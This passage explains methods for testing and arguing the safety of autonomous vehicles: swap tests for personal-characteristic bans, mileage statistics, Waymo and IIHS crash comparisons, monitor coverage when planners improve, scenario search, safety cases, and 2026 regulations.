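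Engineers can test compliance with the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics without deciding which person the car should protect. They change only a protected characteristic and check whether the car's choice changes.

This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, which compares two runs of a system when nobody can say what the correct result of a single run would be. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that creates such tests from traffic rules. One test adds a red light to a junction and checks that the car slows down. For the ban on personal characteristics, the expected result is that nothing changes:

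1. Build a simulated scene in which the car has to pass close to either a child on the left or an adult on the right.
2. Swap the two people, keeping their positions, movements and everything else the same.
3. Compare the verdicts, the violation scores and the chosen trajectories.

If the car passes closer to the person on the right both times, the layout of the scene explains the choice. If it passes closer to the adult both times, age or something correlated with it, such as height, influenced the choice.

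An influence can change the scores without changing the verdicts. For example, if the risk cap is 0.0035, a trajectory with a calculated risk of 0.0031 to an adult and 0.0034 to a child in the same position passes in both cases, even though the calculation depends on who is there. Some planners make random choices, so the engineers should also repeat each scene unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance.

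They should run the test in two ways. Changing only the label in the checker's list of objects tests the checker's own rules. Changing the person in the camera images also tests perception and prediction, where age can affect the calculated risk before the checker receives it. In ordinary driving, by contrast, replacing an adult with a child may make the car slow down, but it should not bring the car closer to anyone else.

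A clean result is only statistical evidence. If the choice stays the same in all 300 randomly selected pairs, the engineers can be 95% confident that it changes in fewer than about 1% of such scenes. For a small checker, they can also use a solver to search for two inputs that differ only in age but lead to different verdicts. If the solver proves that none exist, age alone never changes the checker's verdict. That proof would not cover a neural network that supplies the checker with risk estimates.

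### Why perception stays outside the proofs

All of these proofs start from a description of the road that the car's perception has to supply. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons why engineers cannot verify perception in the same way. First, nobody has a precise specification to verify it against, because developers use machine learning for the tasks they cannot define in a formula, such as recognising a pedestrian. Second, modern neural networks are too large and complicated for current proof methods.

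Engineers can partly account for measurement errors by assuming a limit on them. In the RSS example, suppose the measured gap may be up to 2 m too long and the front car's measured speed up to 1 m/s too high. At a true speed of 19 m/s, the front car stops in 22.6 m instead of 25 m. This shorter stopping distance and the 2 m gap error together raise the required distance from 43.2 m to 47.6 m. With that margin, the safety proof applies again as long as the errors stay within the limits.

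No margin helps when the detector misses a vehicle completely. Proven rules alone would not have been enough in the Uber crash in Tempe either, because a checker with the same wrong information could have accepted the trajectory that hit Elaine Herzberg. Proofs about the rules can't establish how often perception makes such errors, so the error rate has to be measured on real roads.

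## Testing the whole vehicle and arguing that it is safe enough

A car whose checker has been proved correct can still be unsafe. Its cameras may miss a pedestrian, its brakes may respond late, or its planner may keep getting into situations that no fallback can resolve. Engineers have to test the whole vehicle to learn how often such failures happen, and each test method has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What engineers do | Main weakness |
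|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | Put the car through chosen situations, on a track or in simulation | A car can pass these and fail in slightly different ones |
| Simulation | Run the software over many virtual miles | Simulated people may not react as real ones do |
| Fault injection | Cause a fault on purpose, such as a frozen camera image, and watch the response | It covers only the faults that somebody thought of |
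| Shadow running | Run new software in a car that a person or older software is driving, and record what it would have done | Nobody on the road reacts to a decision that the car doesn't carry out |
| Road data | Count crashes and violations per mile | Serious events are rare, and people may get hurt before the numbers are clear |

Such tests can expose a poor system quickly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to reject a system like that, but showing that a good system is safe enough takes far more.

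### How many miles would be enough

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who introduced RSS, argue that test driving alone cannot supply the evidence. Suppose a car has an accident in any given hour with probability *p*, and engineers test it for 1/*p* hours. The chance that they see no accident at all is

(1 − p)^(1/p).

For any *p* below 0.1, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), so this chance is at least e^(−2), or about 14%. This bound is cautious, since the chance is close to e^(−1), or 37%, when *p* is very small. To bring it down to 5%, the engineers need about 3/*p* hours without an accident, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

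Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. A million hours at 30 mph is 30 million miles, so they estimate that it would take that much driving to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. They expect society to demand a car that is a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles to show. Both figures triple at the 5% significance level. A fleet driving five million miles a week would need 115 years to cover 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software could introduce a new kind of failure, so the fleet would have to start the test again.

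They also doubt that simulation can replace the missing miles. Suppose a simulator accurately predicted one planner's accident rate. Engineers then install a new planner that, very rarely, makes a strange movement that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't react to that movement, the simulator misses the problem, even though it was accurate for the old planner.

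The mileage argument is strongest for deaths because they are rare. Injury crashes are more common. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be good evidence that a self-driving car has them less often.

### Crash rates from driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes on non-freeway roads with those of human drivers in the same areas.

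| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 3, 80 and 183), with the human rate taken as exact. Random variation in the human rate is small enough to ignore because the rate is based on billions of miles, but the intervals don't account for errors in how Waymo estimated it.

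Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police-recorded crashes, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash rate with the one-in-200 figure would make it look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver.

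Police never hear about many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and gives almost the same result, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

Waymo says that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Human drivers on these streets probably have fewer fatal accidents than the RSS paper's round figure of one per 30 million miles, so a comparison needs more miles than that figure suggests. Waymo has driven nine times that distance, over which human drivers would have had about nine fatal accidents at the paper's rate, enough for a rough comparison.

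### Independent checks on the numbers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 such crashes from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes rated "yes" or "maybe" than human drivers had police-reported crashes.

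According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The calculation used in the table gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75%, which does not account for errors in judging the descriptions. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own figure.

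The two comparisons differ most in Austin, where Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, but the small IIHS sample makes that gap hard to interpret. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the IIHS figure is 35% and includes crashes without injuries. The human benchmarks may also explain part of the gap, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted its benchmark towards the busier streets that its cars use.

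Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang estimates that the lack of occupants to injure accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. That is a good answer for the crash rate, but a comparison of injuries per crash still has to adjust for empty cars, as Jang does.

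Jang's study is also relevant to false rejections, because if a checker often braked for no reason, other drivers would run into the back of the car. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). This could mean that they rarely hit others, that their braking leads other drivers to hit them, or both. The IIHS figures support the first explanation more. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

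The companies write the crash descriptions, which can affect the results. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' text. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end comparison.

These data are good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed much less than human drivers on the streets where they have operated. They are much weaker evidence about the check stage, because nobody outside the company knows how many crashes that stage prevented. They combine many software releases, so they cannot show that the newest one is safe. They also leave out violations that hurt nobody, including the school-bus incidents that continued after Waymo's fix. A similar comparison is hard to make for other companies,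 because no national rule requires them to report mileage and most publish little or none.

### When a better planner makes the checker worse

Engineers might hope to test the planner and the checker separately. If the planner creates 10 hazards over a given distance and the checker catches 90% of them, one crash remains. If a better planner creates only five, the same checker should leave half a crash on average.

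But the checker may not catch 90% of the new planner's hazards. The new planner may have learned to avoid the easy ones, such as a stationary car straight ahead, which the checker was good at catching. If the checker catches only 70% of the five that remain, the other 1.5 lead to crashes. The car then crashes 50% more often, even though the new planner creates half as many hazards.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car using its own sensors, while a separate monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version with the same monitor on 2,400 trips with different amounts of traffic.

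The table compares the second and fifth versions with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the complete car's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

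The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. The simulated car was extremely unsafe, there was only one series of training, and the complete car still became safer between the first version and the last. The researchers also allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a collision, so it could never cause a crash. On a real road, a planner that learns bold but safe manoeuvres might trigger needless hard braking, which is another way a better planner could make the car more dangerous.

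Engineers therefore need to retest the planner and checker together after every update to either one. The guarantee that Wan and colleagues propose for any planner does not remove this need, because it limits the chance that the permitted set contains any unsafe action. It does not limit changes in the share of hazards that a checker catches, which is an average over the hazards that one planner created.

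### Measuring both kinds of error

Terrosi and colleagues measure missed hazards through *coverage*, the number of crashes that the monitor prevents divided by the number that would happen without it. They let the car drive without the monitor and record everything it does. If it crashes, they replay the trip and switch on emergency braking two seconds before the impact. They don't drive the trip again with the monitor on, because an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never meets the hazard.

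Estimating a checker's coverage precisely takes many examples. If a checker catches 90 of 100 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage is 82% to 95%, so it could be missing anywhere from 5% to 18% of hazards.

Terrosi and colleagues measure false rejections by the *false alarm rate*, the share of safe moments at which the monitor raises an alarm. It was between 0.4% and 1%. Because the simulation checks ten moments a second, a rate of 0.5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, though several in a row may belong to the same event. A rate per hour or per mile would better show what passengers would experience.

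Shadow running can measure false rejections on real roads. If a new checker rejects one trajectory in 100,000 at ten cycles a second, engineers have a case to review about every 2.8 hours of driving. They must judge whether each rejected trajectory was safe, as Pek did by hand for the 101 failed checks on a human-driven route. A car can follow too closely for years without hitting anyone, so the absence of a crash doesn't prove that a trajectory was safe.

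Missed hazards are harder to find this way because the checker raises no alarm. Reviewing approved trajectories at random doesn't help much. As with the swap tests in the previous section, 300 clean results only show that the rate of unsafe approvals is probably below about 1%, which at ten cycles a second could still mean 360 an hour. Reviewers can search more efficiently by starting from crashes, near misses, sudden braking and traffic violations, and looking up the checker's decisions in the seconds before each one.

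Engineers use fault injection to cause missed hazards deliberately. In the first section's example, the car needs 21.75 m to brake at 6 m/s² and stop 3 m behind the van. Suppose engineers delay the checker's information by 0.3 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car travels another 4.5 m before it brakes and hits the van at 4.2 m/s. The test shows whether the checker detects the delay and triggers the fallback early enough.

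Engineers can use the same method to test whether the checker is independent of the planner. They delete a pedestrian from the planner's list of objects and see whether the checker still rejects a trajectory through that person. If it doesn't, the checker depends on the planner's list, even if its designers documented it as independent.

### Searching for hard scenes that a car can survive

Test scenes are most useful when they are difficult but not impossible. In the earlier example of two cars braking hard from 20 m/s, the rear car needs a gap of at least 8.3 m even if it reacts instantly. At 5 m, braking cannot prevent a collision, so testers learn little about the software from a crash. At 60 m, almost any system will pass. At 12 m, the car can stop in time if it reacts in less than 0.2 seconds.

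Ruan and colleagues designed ScenePilot to search for scenes of this third kind. A learning program controls the other vehicles and gets two scores at every step. One score, φ, estimates how close the tested car is to a crash. The other, σ, is zero or more if some combination of braking and steering could still prevent a collision, and negative if nothing could. The search works as follows:

1. The program moves the other vehicles, and the tested car responds.
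2. If σ is below a chosen threshold now or at the next step, the program learns to make the scene easier to survive.
3. Otherwise, it learns to raise φ and make a crash more likely.
4. The threshold changes during training, so that the program finds scenes at different distances from the physical limit.

In tests on eight traffic situations with three simple driving programs, 89% of ScenePilot's scenes ended in a collision, compared with 83% for the best earlier method. These programs were easy to make crash because each received only four numbers about its surroundings, one of which indicated whether a vehicle was ahead. In a left-turn test with more capable driving systems, including one that worked from raw sensor data, collision rates were mostly between 11% and 16%.

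The scenes can also help improve a planner. After Ruan and colleagues retrained one driving program on them, its collision rate in difficult scenes on new routes fell from 85% to 7%. Retraining on scenes from the best earlier method lowered it to 13%, although that method did better in the two situations with obstacles. The new routes contained the same eight situations used in training, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of situations.

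To test a check stage, engineers should run the search against the planner and checker together. If σ was still positive a moment before a crash, the checker may have missed a hazard. After retraining the planner, engineers have to search again, because the new planner may leave the checker with different hazards. They also need to know how often such scenes occur on real roads before they can convert the collision rate into crashes per mile.

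### The safety case

Since no single test is enough, developers combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Part of a safety case for stopped school buses might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staying stopped outranks clearing the way for other vehicles | Model checking of the rule order |
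| The car recognises active signals | Miss rate on hand-labelled video, by day and night |
| Remote workers identify the signals correctly | Error rate on recorded scenes with known answers |
| The planner and checker together obey the rule | Replays of recorded bus stops for every software release |
| The rule works in service | Violations per 10,000 encounters with stopped buses |

The developer should set the acceptable error rates before seeing the results. If the fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses without a violation, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. The developer must separately justify in the safety case why that rate is low enough.

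*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's method. A safety case should explain the system, how the company developed it, how the company measures safety and what the tests found. It must also justify the acceptance criteria and show that the methods for checking them are credible. Waymo (2026) says in a September post that its driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment. The company uses its crash statistics to check this process later, and does not use them to define what is safe enough. The paper is an overview of the method, so outsiders can't use it to check the safety case for a particular release.

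Three standards help developers decide what to include:

- **UL 4600** is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. It is built around the safety case and lists topics that the case has to address, but sets no pass mark for driving performance.
- **ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that fails to recognise an unusual vehicle.
- **ISO/TS 5083**, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems.

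None of these standards specifies which traffic rule should give way to another or whose risk a car may raise. An ISO 21448 analysis should still cover a wrong rule order, because the hazard comes from a poor specification rather than a broken part. A developer who follows the standard should therefore look for conflicts between rules, but has to decide how to search for them and rank the rules.

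### What regulators require in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two regulations because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as the UK and the members of the EU. The other is a global technical regulation under a treaty that includes the United States, where it has no effect until the government adopts it into national law.

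The proposed global regulation would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, tests in simulation and on tracks and real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The adopted rules require auditors to examine the safety management system and manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, UN News (2026) reports. The argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggests that manufacturers should show this again for each new planner.

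Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the draft regulations as a framework based on the safety case. They do not set a single number that every car must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits systems that can meet endless different situations, but it depends heavily on how critically the authorities read each safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

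The main requirements in these summaries do not include a separate item for conflicts between rules or for ethical constraints. GlobalAutoRegs also describes draft guidance on the regulations, which covers how a car performs in normal, critical and failure situations. A manufacturer could present evidence about conflicting rules in the material on critical situations or in the safety case, and an authority could ask for it there.

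The EU's 2022 regulation is more specific about ethics. A manufacturer seeking approval must show that its car obeys the bans on weighting people by personal characteristics and on putting passengers first. The swap test from the previous section could provide some of that evidence. Neither ban specifies which traffic rule should take priority when two conflict.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard and leaves the details to a separate Statement of Safety Principles. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The Act does not rank conflicting traffic rules or limit how a car may distribute risk.

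US manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In June 2025, it raised the threshold for crash reports closer to the level at which human drivers have to call the police. That should make future comparisons with human drivers easier, but Teoh and colleagues also want better national data on the miles that automated vehicles drive. The federal system didn't require Waymo to show in advance how its school-bus rule ranked against its other rules.
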